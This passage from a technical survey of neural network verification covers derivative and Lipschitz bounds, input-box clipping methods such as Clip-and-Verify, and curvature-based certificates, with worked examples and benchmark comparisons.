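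Linear bounds on the margin itself usually do better than Fast-Lip's derivative bounds. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lip with Fast-Lin, an early form of linear bound propagation. On a two-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip certified changes of up to 0.025 per pixel and Fast-Lin 0.031. On a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR, a dataset of small color photographs, Fast-Lip certified 0.00008 and Fast-Lin 0.00134, about 17 times as much. When the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes, Fast-Lip did better on the two-layer network (5.10 against 3.88), but not on the deep ones. This may be one reason later verifiers mostly bound the output directly instead of computing derivative intervals.

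Some verifiers do discard boxes with a Lipschitz constant. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe ReachLipBnB, a verifier from 2023 that splits the input box. For a margin, its bound amounts to

$$m(x)\ge m(c)-L\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The program can compute $L$ once and use it on every box, which takes much less computation than bounding the Jacobian again each time. But $L$ is a single constant, so it doesn't capture how steepness differs between inputs. In the example with $m(c)=0.7$, the derivative intervals allow a gradient of length up to $\sqrt5$, and the formula gives 0.068 instead of 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab's own verifier tightens this bound by using the gradient at the center and bounds on second derivatives.

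### Linear bounds on the derivatives

Shi, Wang and colleagues applied linear bound propagation to a network's derivatives in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022). They treated the backward pass as an extension of the network, so the Jacobian became an output they could bound like any other.

The difficult step is at a ReLU whose slope could be anything from 0 to 1. The backward pass multiplies this slope by an intermediate derivative $J$. If $J$ lies in $[-1.5,1.5]$, RecurJac bounds the product by the constants $-1.5$ and $1.5$. Shi and colleagues use the lines

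$$\tfrac12(J-1.5)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(J+1.5),$$

which are only half as far apart. They also keep $J$ in the formula, so terms that contain it can cancel later. Shi and colleagues proved that no other linear bounds on this product are tighter. They also fix a slope at 0 or 1 only if the ReLU's input stays strictly on one side of zero, which is what Hansen's rule for deleting a box requires.

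When time allows, their program also splits on the state of individual ReLUs. In Neurify, such splits produced pieces that were no longer boxes, which ruled out the monotonicity test. That problem need not arise here. A program could bound a derivative on every piece and combine the results into one interval for the original box. (The procedure leaves out points where the ReLU's input is within about $10^{-9}$ of zero, and a strict proof would have to include them.)

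On the smallest test network, the exact Lipschitz constant was 12.13. Shi and colleagues got a bound of 12.28 without splitting, and RecurJac got 12.38. The difference was much greater on large networks. For a six-layer TinyImageNet classifier, Shi and colleagues got 25,096 and RecurJac got 714,189. Even the smaller bound allows a score to change by 10 when every pixel changes by 0.0004, so it is of little use for proving boxes safe. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes Shi and colleagues' method, with splitting, as nearly as tight as exact computation. The direct evidence comes from very small networks, because the exact solver did not finish on larger ones.

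Shi and colleagues also used the signs of the derivatives to prove monotonicity. They trained a network on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its full range, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the derivative of the high-income score was always positive. The table shows the percentage of people for whom each method proved that the score rises with the feature.

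| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score falls with any feature for anyone. For the remaining people, the score may go up and down, or the bounds may be too loose. Each test covers only a line segment, which makes it easier than Hansen's test, which covers a full box where all the inputs vary together.

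More recent work has concentrated on Lipschitz constants. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified local constants layer by layer, so the work grows only linearly with depth. On very small regions, its results approach the norm of the Jacobian at the center, which is about as low as a valid constant can be. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for piecewise linear networks. Such a network has a constant Jacobian on each linear piece, so *ExLipBaB* searches for the piece whose Jacobian has the largest norm. It uses branch and bound, always splitting the part of the input region with the highest upper bound.

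A Lipschitz constant is enough for the mean-value bound, but it cannot replace derivative intervals in the monotonicity test. It gives only an upper bound on the gradient's norm, so it cannot rule out a gradient of zero.

### Checking only the faces of a box

Liang, Ren and colleagues prove some networks safe by checking only the faces of the input box (*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, 2022). Their method relies on homeomorphisms, which are continuous maps with a continuous inverse. A homeomorphism takes the boundary of the box to the boundary of the set of outputs. If the outputs from the faces all lie in a safe region without holes, the outputs from the interior must lie there too.

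To test for a homeomorphism, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of the Jacobian is never zero on the box. The network must therefore be smooth and have as many outputs as inputs.

This test also excludes stationary points. For a property $a^\top F(x)>b$, the gradient of the margin is $J^\top a$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network $F$. If the determinant of $J$ is never zero in the box, then $J^\top a$ is never zero there for any nonzero vector $a$, so no linear property can have its lowest margin in the interior of the box.

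A nonzero Jacobian determinant does not guarantee a homeomorphism on a large box, although Liang and colleagues treat it as sufficient. The map $(e^x\cos y,\,e^x\sin y)$ has Jacobian determinant $e^{2x}$, which is never zero, yet it takes the same value at $(x, y)$ and $(x, y+2\pi)$. The method is still valid for linear properties because the gradient argument does not need the map to be one-to-one.

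Hansen's monotonicity test needs more information about one margin, since a particular derivative must keep its sign, but it identifies the face that contains the minimum. The determinant test leaves all $2n$ faces to check. This difference matters more with more inputs. If a program cuts each side into $k$ parts, the whole box has $k^n$ pieces and its faces have $2n\,k^{n-1}$, which is fewer by a factor of $k/(2n)$. With two inputs and $k=100$, checking only the faces reduces 10,000 pieces to 400, as in one of Liang and colleagues' examples. With five inputs and $k=10$, it saves nothing. Reducing the box to a single face always saves a factor of $k$.

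On a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, Liang and colleagues proved a property in 0.062 seconds by checking 20 pieces of the box's boundary. Checking the whole box took 64 pieces and 0.741 seconds. On a neural ODE, a network defined by a differential equation, checking only the boundary reduced the time from 671 to 221 seconds.

When the determinant test fails on the whole box, the program can apply it to smaller boxes and drop those that pass, provided they do not touch the edge of the initial box. In one example with 40,000 small boxes, 31,473 passed. The program still had to check 9,071 boxes, including 544 that had passed but touched the edge. Like Hansen's method, this discards boxes by location and keeps those that touch the edge.

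Liang and colleagues call the interval bounds on the determinant coarse. In a later paper, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), they say the test takes too much computation to be practical and offer an alternative that needs no derivative bounds. It applies if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation functions are continuous and strictly increasing or decreasing. The network is then an open map, which means it maps open sets to open sets, so only boundary points of the input region can produce boundary points of the output set.

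The aircraft networks do not qualify, because they widen from 5 inputs to 50 neurons and the ReLU is flat on one side. A program can still use the method from a network's widest layer onward. In a small sigmoid network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, Liang and colleagues bounded the first hidden layer with intervals and then propagated only the eight faces of the resulting four-dimensional box. The two output intervals were 5% and 10% narrower than those from ordinary interval arithmetic.

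If the leaky-ReLU networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment have full-rank weight matrices, their scores have no local minimum in the interior of a region. This holds even at kinks and for any number of layers.

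## Clip-and-Verify: shrinking boxes with a known threshold

Verifiers that split the input all use some form of the cutoff test. When the test cannot discard a box, the program usually splits the whole box, including any part where the lower bound already proves the margin is positive. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove that part first. The method closely resembles Hansen's linear method but uses a threshold known in advance.

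### Searching for a counterexample

Hansen's program evaluates the function at the center of each new box to lower its incumbent. A verifier's threshold is already zero, so evaluating a point helps only if the point violates the property, and a small positive margin is no more useful than a large one.

ReluVal tests the middle of each box that it cannot prove safe. Later verifiers often use a gradient attack, which starts at some point, takes a short step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, returns to the box if the step left it, and repeats.

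Both searches can fail on a small network that Zhou and colleagues use as an illustration:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-7x_2+6)-\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1-x_2-7).$$

The property is $f\ge0$ on $[-1,2]\times[-2,1]$. At the midpoint, $f=10$. Gradient descent from there raises $x_2$ and slightly lowers $x_1$ until the first ReLU switches off near $(0.3,\,0.9)$. Both ReLUs are then inactive, so $f$ and its gradient are zero and the search stops. But $f(2,1)=1-2=-1$, so the property is false. (Zhou and colleagues prove it only for the part of the box where the first ReLU is inactive, and there it does hold.)

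CROWN's lower bound suggests a better point to try. With a line of slope 1 below the first ReLU, the bound is

$$f(x)\ge\frac{78-7x_1-121x_2}{18},$$

which is lowest at $(2,1)$. Evaluating the network at that corner finds the violation immediately. The lowest point of a bound is not always a violation, but the program can find it from the signs of the coefficients.

A fixed threshold also lets a program skip some of its bound computations. As the program keeps splitting, the lower bound usually rises until it passes zero. In an optimizer, this crossing point would move whenever the incumbent fell. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the crossing point by making several splits at once. The method increases the number of splits exponentially until the bound is positive, then uses binary search to find where it first became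 positive. This reduced average running time by 17–30% on 500 image-classification problems. The method splits ReLUs, but the same search could be tried with bisections of the input box.

### Clipping with one linear bound

Suppose bound propagation gives the lower bound $2x_1+x_2-1$ for the margin on $[0,1]\times[0,1]$. The bound is $-1$ at the origin, so the program cannot discard the whole box. But the margin is positive wherever $2x_1+x_2>1$, so the program only needs to check the remaining points. Since $x_2$ is never negative, these points all have $x_1\le0.5$. Solving for $x_2$ in the same way gives $x_2\le1$, which already holds throughout the box. The program keeps $[0,\,0.5]\times[0,1]$ and discards the other half.

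For a general bound $p^\top x+q$ on a box with center $\hat x$ and half-widths $r_i$, the unproved points satisfy $p^\top x+q\le0$. To restrict $x_i$, the program gives every other variable the value that makes the bound lowest. This leaves

$$p_i x_i\le -q-\sum_{j\ne i}\left(p_j\hat x_j-|p_j|r_j\right).$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives a new upper limit for $x_i$ if $p_i$ is positive and a new lower limit if $p_i$ is negative. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping and prove that it gives the smallest box containing all the points the bound leaves unproved.

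We can also write the result in terms of how far the bound falls short. Let $-d$ be its lowest value on the box and $w_i=2r_i$ the width of side $i$. Clipping keeps the fraction

$$\frac{d}{|p_i|w_i}$$

of that side, or the whole side if this number is 1 or more. The denominator is the amount by which the bound changes across the side, much like the smear that ReluVal uses to choose a split. In the example, the shortfall $d$ is 1 and the bound changes by 2 across $x_1$ and by 1 across $x_2$, so only $x_1$ shrinks.

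This explains why relaxed clipping can fail with many inputs. Take 100 inputs in $[0,1]$ and the bound $0.1(x_1+\dots+x_{100})-1$. The bound is positive wherever the inputs average more than 0.1, which is almost the entire box. But its minimum is $-1$, and moving one input from 0 to 1 raises it by only 0.1, so clipping removes nothing. Zhou and colleagues also expect the method to be less effective with very many inputs.

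On the two-input network, relaxed clipping does much better. CROWN's bound falls short by about 3.17 and varies by 20.17 across the range of $x_2$. The program can therefore keep only the points with $x_2\ge0.529$, which removes 84% of the box in one step. The violation at $(2,1)$ is in the part that remains.

Clipping never removes the corner where the bound is lowest, so clipping again with the same bound has no effect. To remove more, the program must compute a new bound on the smaller box or split that box. Splitting before clipping can remove more than clipping first. If the program clips the square in the first example and then bisects $x_2$, the two halves have a total area of 0.5. If it bisects $x_2$ first and clips each half with the original bound, it keeps $[0,\,0.5]\times[0,\,0.5]$ and $[0,\,0.25]\times[0.5,\,1]$, with a total area of 0.375. Zhou and colleagues call this change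 to the loop "reordering."

Saving the earlier bound also helps because the optimized bounds in α,β-CROWN sometimes get worse after a split. On one of five networks that Ren and colleagues tested, this happened at least once on about 28% of the paths through the search tree. Clipping with the earlier bound preserves the results already proved with it.

Relaxed clipping discards only points where the margin is proved positive, so everything it removes is safe even if the search never finishes. A verifier could use it together with Hansen's monotonicity test, because neither method removes the global minimizer unless the program has proved that the margin there is positive. Hansen rounded his roots outward, but the clipping procedure that Zhou and colleagues published does not do this with its new limits, so a rounding error could in principle remove an unproved point.

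### When the program does not know the threshold

A program that must find the exact range of an output, rather than check a given limit, needs a true incumbent $\bar f$. Clipping still works with $\bar f$ in place of zero, keeping the points where $p^\top x+q\le\bar f$.

In the two-input network, clipping removes more of the box when the threshold is lower. If the program has evaluated only the midpoint, the incumbent is 10 and clipping removes 35% of the box. With a known threshold of zero, it removes 84%. Once the program has evaluated $(2,1)$, the incumbent is $-1$ and clipping removes 89%. No incumbent could do better, because $-1$ is the minimum. To find the upper end of the range, the program would repeat the search with $-f$.

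If the property $f\ge0$ is true, no incumbent can fall below zero, so the known threshold of zero always removes at least as much of the box as an incumbent would. Tapamo Kahou's pruning test also saved more time when his solver was given the minimum in advance.

### Comparison with Hansen's linear method

With the threshold at zero, Hansen's linear method keeps the points whose offset $t_j$ from the center satisfies $U+Vt_j\le0$. Here $V$ is the derivative enclosure $G_j=[b_1,b_2]$. If $M_i$ is the largest absolute value in $G_i$, the lower end of $U$ is

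$$a=m(\hat x)-\sum_{i\ne j}M_i r_i .$$

Hansen lists the solutions for each combination of signs. If $a\le0$ and $b_1>0$, the program keeps the points with $t_j\le-a/b_1$. If $a>0$ and $b_1<0<b_2$, it deletes the points between $-a/b_2$ and $-a/b_1$, which can leave a piece on each side. If $a\le0$ and $b_1<0<b_2$, it deletes nothing.

Now replace each enclosure $G_i$ by the single number $p_i$, and replace $m(\hat x)$ by the value of the linear bound at the center, $p^\top\hat x+q$. For positive $p_j$, the condition becomes

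$$t_j\le-\frac{p^\top\hat x+q-\sum_{i\ne j}|p_i|r_i}{p_j}.$$

Adding $\hat x_j$ to both sides gives the formula for relaxed clipping. The algebra is the same, but Hansen's lower bound is exact at the center and can fall in both directions from there, while a linear bound has the same slope everywhere.

Either can remove more. Consider the margin

$$m(x)=x+1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+0.2$$

on $[-1,1]$. It is never below 0.2. Its derivative lies in $[-0.5,\,1]$ and $m(0)=0.2$, so Hansen's method deletes the points between $-0.2$ and $0.4$, which is 30% of the interval. Linear bound propagation can use either 0 or $-x$ as the line below $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With 0, the margin is at least $x+0.2$, and clipping leaves $[-1,\,-0.2]$. With $-x$, it is at least $0.2-0.5x$, and clipping leaves $[0.4,\,1]$. Each bound removes more than Hansen's method does. A program that used both would have no points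 left and would have proved the property.

Hansen's method does better on the margin $m(x)=0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=0.5-|x|$ over the same interval. CROWN's lower bound is the constant $-0.5$, so clipping removes nothing. Hansen's method deletes the points between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which are exactly those with a positive margin.

Derivative intervals can also supply linear bounds for clipping. The program starts at one end of the input interval, where $x$ can move in only one direction, so it needs only one end of the derivative interval. In the first example, $m(-1)=0.7$ and the slope is at least $-0.5$, which gives the bound $0.7-0.5(x+1)=0.2-0.5x$. Starting from $m(1)=1.2$ gives $x+0.2$, and these are the same two bounds as before. With more variables, the program starts at a corner of the box.

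Relaxed clipping is more convenient for current verifiers because they already compute a linear bound on each box, while Hansen's method would need a separate backward pass to bound the derivatives. With a single linear bound, the verifier can also restrict all the variables at once, which suits a graphics processor, and the resulting box is as small as if it had restricted them one at a time. In Hansen's method, narrowing one variable's interval can help narrow the next, so the order matters.

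Zhou and colleagues cite no work on interval global optimization. The closest predecessor they mention is Contract-Simple, a 2020 method by Bak and colleagues that uses one output inequality to shrink a zonotope, a polytope formed by applying a linear map to a box. Zhou and colleagues present relaxed clipping as a generalization of this method.

### Properties with several inequalities

A program can apply several linear bounds together only if an unproved point must satisfy all the resulting constraints. This depends on whether "and" or "or" joins the property's inequalities.

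Suppose an input $x$ lies in $[0,1]$ and the two margins are $x-0.4$ and $0.6-x$. If the property requires at least one positive margin, a violation must satisfy both $x\le0.4$ and $x\ge0.6$. No such point exists, so the property holds. If the property requires both margins to be positive, a violation need only satisfy one of these conditions. The property then fails, for example at $x=0$, but a program that applied both constraints would have no points left and would wrongly report that the property holds.

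Zhou and colleagues write that all the bounds can be used for properties joined by "and", but applying them together to one box is unsound. The wording may come from the competition's file format, which describes a violation instead of the property, so "and" in the file corresponds to "or" in the property. For a property whose inequalities are joined by "and", the program can keep a separate box for each inequality or keep the smallest box that contains every unproved point.

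Even when a program is allowed to apply all the constraints, clipping with one at a time can miss their combined effect. On $[0,2]\times[0,2]$, the constraints $x_1+x_2\le2$ and $x_1-x_2\le0$ together imply $x_1\le1$. Neither constraint shortens any side of the box by itself, so relaxed clipping removes nothing.

### Complete clipping

Relaxed clipping often leaves some safe points in the box. In the example with the bound $2x_1+x_2-1$, the unproved points form a triangle that fills only half of the clipped box. Complete clipping uses the triangle itself to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network.

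Suppose the input to one ReLU is $z=x_1+x_2-1.2$. On the original square, $z$ can be as large as 0.8. On the clipped box it can still reach 0.3, so the ReLU might be active. On the triangle, $x_1+x_2$ is at most 1, so $z\le-0.2$ and the ReLU is certainly inactive.

To find this limit, the program chooses a weight $\beta\ge0$ and considers

$$z-\beta(2x_1+x_2-1).$$

At an unproved point, the expression in parentheses is zero or negative, so the whole expression is at least $z$. Its maximum over the square is therefore an upper bound on $z$ at every unproved point. With $\beta=0$ that bound is 0.8, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is $-0.2$. The best $\beta$ is either zero or a value that makes one input's coefficient zero (here 0.5 or 1), so the program sorts these values and finds where the bound stops improving. An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Zhou and colleagues that this is equivalent to the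 continuous knapsack problem, which is known to be solvable by sorting.

With several constraints, the program adjusts one weight at a time. It may stop before finding the best weights, but any nonnegative weights give a valid bound. On a hard aircraft instance, one round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds and gave bounds with an average error of 0.00085. The commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had an average error of 0.0007.

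The new bounds may not hold for points the program has already proved safe, but those points need no further checking. Constraint propagation, the most effective addition to Markót and Schichl's interval solver, carries a limit on the result backward one operation at a time. Complete clipping instead turns the limit into a constraint on the inputs and applies it directly to chosen neurons.

### Results on input-splitting benchmarks

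Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three competition benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by splitting the input. The acasxu benchmark contains the aircraft networks, lsnc concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for computer systems such as databases. The table shows the number of boxes and total time in seconds for the instances each version proved.

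| Version | acasxu boxes | Time | lsnc boxes | Time | nn4sys boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7,154,387 | 280.51 | 142,293,985 | 115.27 | 4,440,252 | 1,580.66 |
| Relaxed | 3,124,100 | 151.37 | 92,402,227 | 99.12 | 2,691,750 | 1,193.89 |
| Relaxed, reordered | 2,557,715 | 150.25 | 66,412,652 | 98.42 | 2,300,894 | 1,166.08 |
| Complete | 1,533,068 | 168.57 | 5,334,421 | 84.30 | 2,141,288 | 2,846.06 |

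Complete clipping always needed the fewest boxes, but it was fastest only on lsnc, where it removed 96.3% of the boxes. It used about one seventeenth as many boxes there as relaxed clipping but took about 15 times as long on each, so the total time was only 15% lower. On nn4sys it used 20% fewer boxes than relaxed clipping but took three times as long on each, which made it slower than no clipping.

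The acasxu times probably overstate the speedup. A separate breakdown in *Clip-and-Verify* shows that, without clipping, the easier instances took 1.03 seconds on average and one hard instance took 19.19 seconds. For the 138 instances that α,β-CROWN proved without clipping, this adds up to about 160 seconds, not 280.51. On the same instances, the breakdown gives about 141 seconds for relaxed clipping, a saving of roughly 12%. Zhou and colleagues mark the 280.51 figure, and the first row's times for lsnc and nn4sys, with the symbol they use for results from the 2024 competition report, so these times may come from a different computer. Comparisons between the versions with clipping are more reliable, and so are the box counts, which do not depend on the computer's speed.

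The large reduction in boxes on acasxu also comes mostly from the one hard instance. Without clipping, that instance took 5,474,527 boxes, about three quarters of the total. Relaxed clipping reduced the count to 291,855 and the time to 2.74 seconds. Complete clipping reduced the count to 112,431 but took 3.57 seconds. On the easier instances, relaxed clipping nearly halved the average number of boxes, from 12,615 to 6,759. The time stayed at about one second, probably because most of it is spent starting the program.

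With clipping, α,β-CROWN also proved one more acasxu instance, which had previously timed out. Relaxed clipping took 9.18 seconds and complete clipping took 6.90 seconds. The extra instance brought the total to 139, which the verifier nnenum had already reached in the 2021 competition.

The best number of neurons to tighten depends on the network. In a separate test on lsnc, the time fell steadily from 13.37 to 7.66 seconds as Zhou and colleagues applied complete clipping to more neurons, up to all of them. On a CIFAR image classifier, tightening all the neurons raised the average time from 4.20 to 8.23 seconds, while tightening only 20 raised it to 4.24.

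Zhou and colleagues describe clipping as part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2025 verification competition, but the ranking does not show how much clipping contributed.

### Larger control problems

The greatest benefit came on problems where a network controls a simulated cartpole or a two-dimensional quadrotor. The task is to prove that a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state, decreases as the system moves. Zhou and colleagues checked this only in a thin shell, where the function lies between 0.2 and 0.20001 for the cartpole and the smaller quadrotor problem. (The shell excludes the equilibrium itself, where the decrease shrinks to zero and bounds of this kind fail.)

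A state can violate the property only if it lies in the shell and the function fails to decrease there, so the program can apply linear constraints from both conditions together.

Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN without clipping could not finish any of the three problems within the three-day limit. On the smaller quadrotor problem, relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and 2.63 billion boxes, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.11 billion boxes. On the larger quadrotor problem, relaxed clipping also timed out, but complete clipping finished in 29 hours. These problems have only six state variables, so a small number of inputs does not by itself make a property easy to prove.

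### Clipping after other kinds of split

Splitting a ReLU also gives the verifier a constraint that clipping can use. In the two-input network, making the first ReLU inactive requires $x_1-7x_2+6\le0$. Relaxed clipping reduces the box to $[-1,1]\times[5/7,\,1]$, where the second ReLU is inactive too. Zhou and colleagues get a lower bound of only $-2$ on this box and use complete clipping to finish the proof. Their bound is weak because they keep a line of slope 1 below the first ReLU. With slope 0, which CROWN also allows, relaxed clipping is enough to prove $f\ge0$.

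Clipping also helped on image classifiers, where splitting the input is impractical. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) uses each proved case to rule out the same combination of ReLU states elsewhere in the search. Adding clipping to this method increased the number of proved CIFAR-100 instances from 121 to 131.

The CLIPPER algorithm in *Closing the Loop* splits a controlled system's state at later time steps as well as at the start. A later state depends on the initial state through the network and the system's dynamics, so splitting it does not generally divide the initial box into smaller boxes. CLIPPER therefore stores the split as a constraint on the later state. A linear bound on the later state in terms of the initial state would convert this into a constraint on the initial state, which relaxed clipping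 could use to shrink the initial box.

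## The concavity test and networks with smooth activations

Hansen's concavity test requires a diagonal entry of the Hessian to be negative throughout the box. A ReLU network never meets this condition, because its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

Accepting zero as well as negative values would make the test unsound. The second derivative of $|x|$ is zero wherever it exists, but the minimum is at the kink. A constant function would also satisfy the test on every box, so the program would discard every box without determining whether the constant is positive.

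### Kinks that bend downward

A ReLU network can still be concave on a box if all its kinks bend downward. Along a straight line through the box, the slope of the margin changes only where a ReLU switches on or off. The change equals the derivative of the margin with respect to that ReLU's output, times the absolute rate at which the ReLU's input changes along the line. This rate is never negative, so the sign of the derivative determines which way the kink bends.

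ReluVal's backward pass already bounds this derivative for every ReLU. If the upper bound is zero or negative for every ReLU with mask $[0,1]$, the margin is concave on the whole box, so its minimum is at a corner.

For example, take the margin $m=3-|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|$ on $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$, with each absolute value made from two ReLUs. Both derivative intervals are $[-2,2]$, so the monotonicity test fails, and CROWN's lower bound is $-1$. But all four ReLUs have output weight $-1$, so $m$ is concave and attains its minimum at a corner. It equals 1 at all four corners, so evaluating it there proves the property.

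To discard a box by location, the program must also rule out a constant margin, because constant functions are concave. Suppose the box lies in the interior of the initial box and the program uses the stricter masks that made Hansen's monotonicity test sound. The margin is then concave slightly beyond the box. A concave function with a minimum at an interior point is constant, so if the margin takes different values at two points of the box, the box contains no global minimizer and the program can delete it.

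This version would rarely succeed on a large box, since a single ReLU that bends upward makes it fail. If each undecided ReLU were independently as likely to bend upward as downward, ten of them would all bend downward on about one box in a thousand. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. The test would therefore work mainly on boxes with few undecided ReLUs, where linear bounds are usually tight already.

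### A smooth example

With smooth activations, Hansen's test works as he wrote it. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+2)+\tanh(2-x).$$

On $[-1,1]$, both neurons have inputs in $[1,3]$, where the slope of the hyperbolic tangent lies between 0.010 and 0.420. The enclosure of $f'$ is therefore about $[-0.41,\,0.41]$, and the monotonicity test fails.

The second derivative of $\tanh z$ is $-2\tanh z\,(1-\tanh^2 z)$, which lies between $-0.640$ and $-0.020$ on $[1,3]$. Adding the two neurons gives

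$$f''(x)\in[-1.279,\,-0.039].$$

The true range is about $[-0.66,\,-0.27]$, so the enclosure is loose, but its upper end is still negative. If the initial box is $[-3,3]$, the program deletes $[-1,1]$. The function $f$ is lowest at $x=\pm3$, where it is about 0.24.

This test discards the box because of where the minimum can lie, so a user who wants to know whether a bound holds throughout the box needs a weaker rule. If a function is concave in $x_i$, it is lowest at one end of that input's interval, so the program can replace the box with the two faces at those ends. Here, $f(-1)$ and $f(1)$ are both about 1.757, which proves $f>1.7$ on the whole box. If the function is concave in each of $k$ inputs separately, $2^k$ faces remain, as with ReluVal's monotonicity rule.

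Linear bound propagation gives the same result in this example. The hyperbolic tangent is concave for positive inputs, so the best line below each neuron is the chord between its endpoints. The slopes of the two chords cancel, and the lower bound is 1.757, the exact minimum. With more inputs, the chord bound is usually below the true minimum, as it was for the four ReLUs above, and checking the corners can give a tighter bound.

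### Curvature certificates for classifiers

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bounded the Hessian of a classifier's margin to find how far an image can move before its label might change. For a network with one hidden layer, output weights $c_j$ and input weight vectors $w_j$, the Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 m(x)=\sum_j c_j\,\sigma''(z_j)\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

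Only the factors $\sigma''(z_j)$ depend on $x$. Replacing each by its largest or smallest possible value gives one matrix above the Hessian and one below it, and Hansen's test uses the diagonal of the upper matrix. But Singla and Feizi mostly bound $\sigma''$ over all real inputs. For the hyperbolic tangent, this range includes both signs, so the diagonal of the upper matrix can never be negative. For deeper networks, they bound only the size of the eigenvalues, by a number $K$, so the Hessian could lie anywhere between $-K$ and $K$ times the identity matrix.

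Their certificate searches for the point $x$ nearest to the image $x_0$ at which the margin is zero. It minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta\,m(x)$$

for a fixed number $\eta$. The Hessian of this expression is the identity plus $\eta\nabla^2m$. If the curvature bounds show that its eigenvalues cannot be negative, the problem is convex and ordinary descent solves it. Each such $\eta$ gives a lower bound on the distance, and the bound is exact if the solution lies on the decision boundary.

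On MNIST networks with layers of 1,024 sigmoid neurons, the results depended heavily on depth. For ordinary networks, the average certified distance was 0.485 with two layers, compared with 0.284 for CROWN, and 0.0045 with four layers, compared with 0.195 for CROWN. When Singla and Feizi penalized curvature during training, the four-layer figure rose to 1.05, compared with 0.41 for CROWN on the same network.

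Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bounded how fast the Jacobian can change, which also limits curvature. If $L_f$ and $L_g$ are Lipschitz constants of two functions, and $L_{Df}$ and $L_{Dg}$ those of their Jacobians, the composition $f\circ g$ satisfies

$$L_{D(f\circ g)}\le L_{Dg}L_f+L_{Df}L_g^2$$

in the Euclidean norm. Applying this layer by layer takes little more than matrix norms, so the method reaches networks with 4 million parameters. It needs no second derivatives, only a gradient without jumps, which still excludes the ReLU.

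Let $L$ be the resulting constant for the margin's gradient. If the margin is $m$ and its gradient has length $g$, the label cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{-g+\sqrt{g^2+2Lm}}{L}.$$

The same constant can prove that a violation exists, because a margin that falls steeply cannot level off immediately. With $m=0.2$, $g=1$ and $L=2$, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.171 but must change somewhere within 0.276. For a CIFAR-10 network that classified 56.19% of images correctly, these two certificates showed that accuracy under changes of up to $36/255$ was between 47.16% and 49.74%.

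Both certificates use curvature to bound the error of the linear approximation. Neither method splits the input, so there are no boxes to discard.

### Verifiers that split the input

Some verifiers for smooth networks use second derivatives while splitting boxes, but none seems to discard a box because the margin curves downward on it.

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, give the quantity the test needs for networks with one hidden layer. They use the same two matrices as Singla and Feizi, but with the range of $\sigma''$ on the current input region. For $f(x)=\tanh(x+2)+\tanh(2-x)$, their formulas give exactly the interval $[-1.279,\,-0.039]$. For deeper networks, they bound only the norm $\gamma$ of the Hessian. That bound would give $[-1.279,\,1.279]$ in this example, and the concavity test would fail.

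They use the Hessian to bound the output. For a margin on a box with center $\hat x$ and half-widths $r_i$, their bound amounts to

$$m(x)\ge m(\hat x)-\sum_i|g_i|\,r_i-\tfrac12\gamma\sum_i r_i^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the center. For the example it gives $f\ge1.928-0.640=1.288$, which is worse than the 1.523 from plain interval arithmetic. The bound depends on the lower end of the second derivative's range, $-1.279$, because strong downward curvature could make the function fall quickly. Hansen's test depends on the upper end, $-0.039$. The curvature that lets Hansen delete the box is thus the curvature that weakens this bound.

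On small boxes the quadratic term shrinks quickly and the bound improves. Sharifi and Fazlyab tested the bound on a quadrotor controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 hyperbolic-tangent neurons. Their method needed 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds, while ReachLipBnB, which uses only a Lipschitz constant, needed 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds. Running time rose steeply with depth. On small random networks, the method took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three.

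Entesari and Fazlyab's 2026 verifier, HITAB, goes one order further by computing the actual Hessian at the center of each box and bounding how fast it can change. To bound a margin from below, HITAB subtracts one term for the most negative curvature at the center and a cubic term for how much the Hessian can change. If the curvature at the center is positive in every direction, the first term is zero, so positive curvature does not raise the bound. On a quadrotor controller of the same size, with a tolerance of 0.01, HITAB needed 120,000 branches and 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 branches and 320 seconds for Sharifi and Fazlyab's method. With a tolerance of 0.001, it used about a quarter as many branches but was only slightly faster, taking 531 seconds compared with 555.

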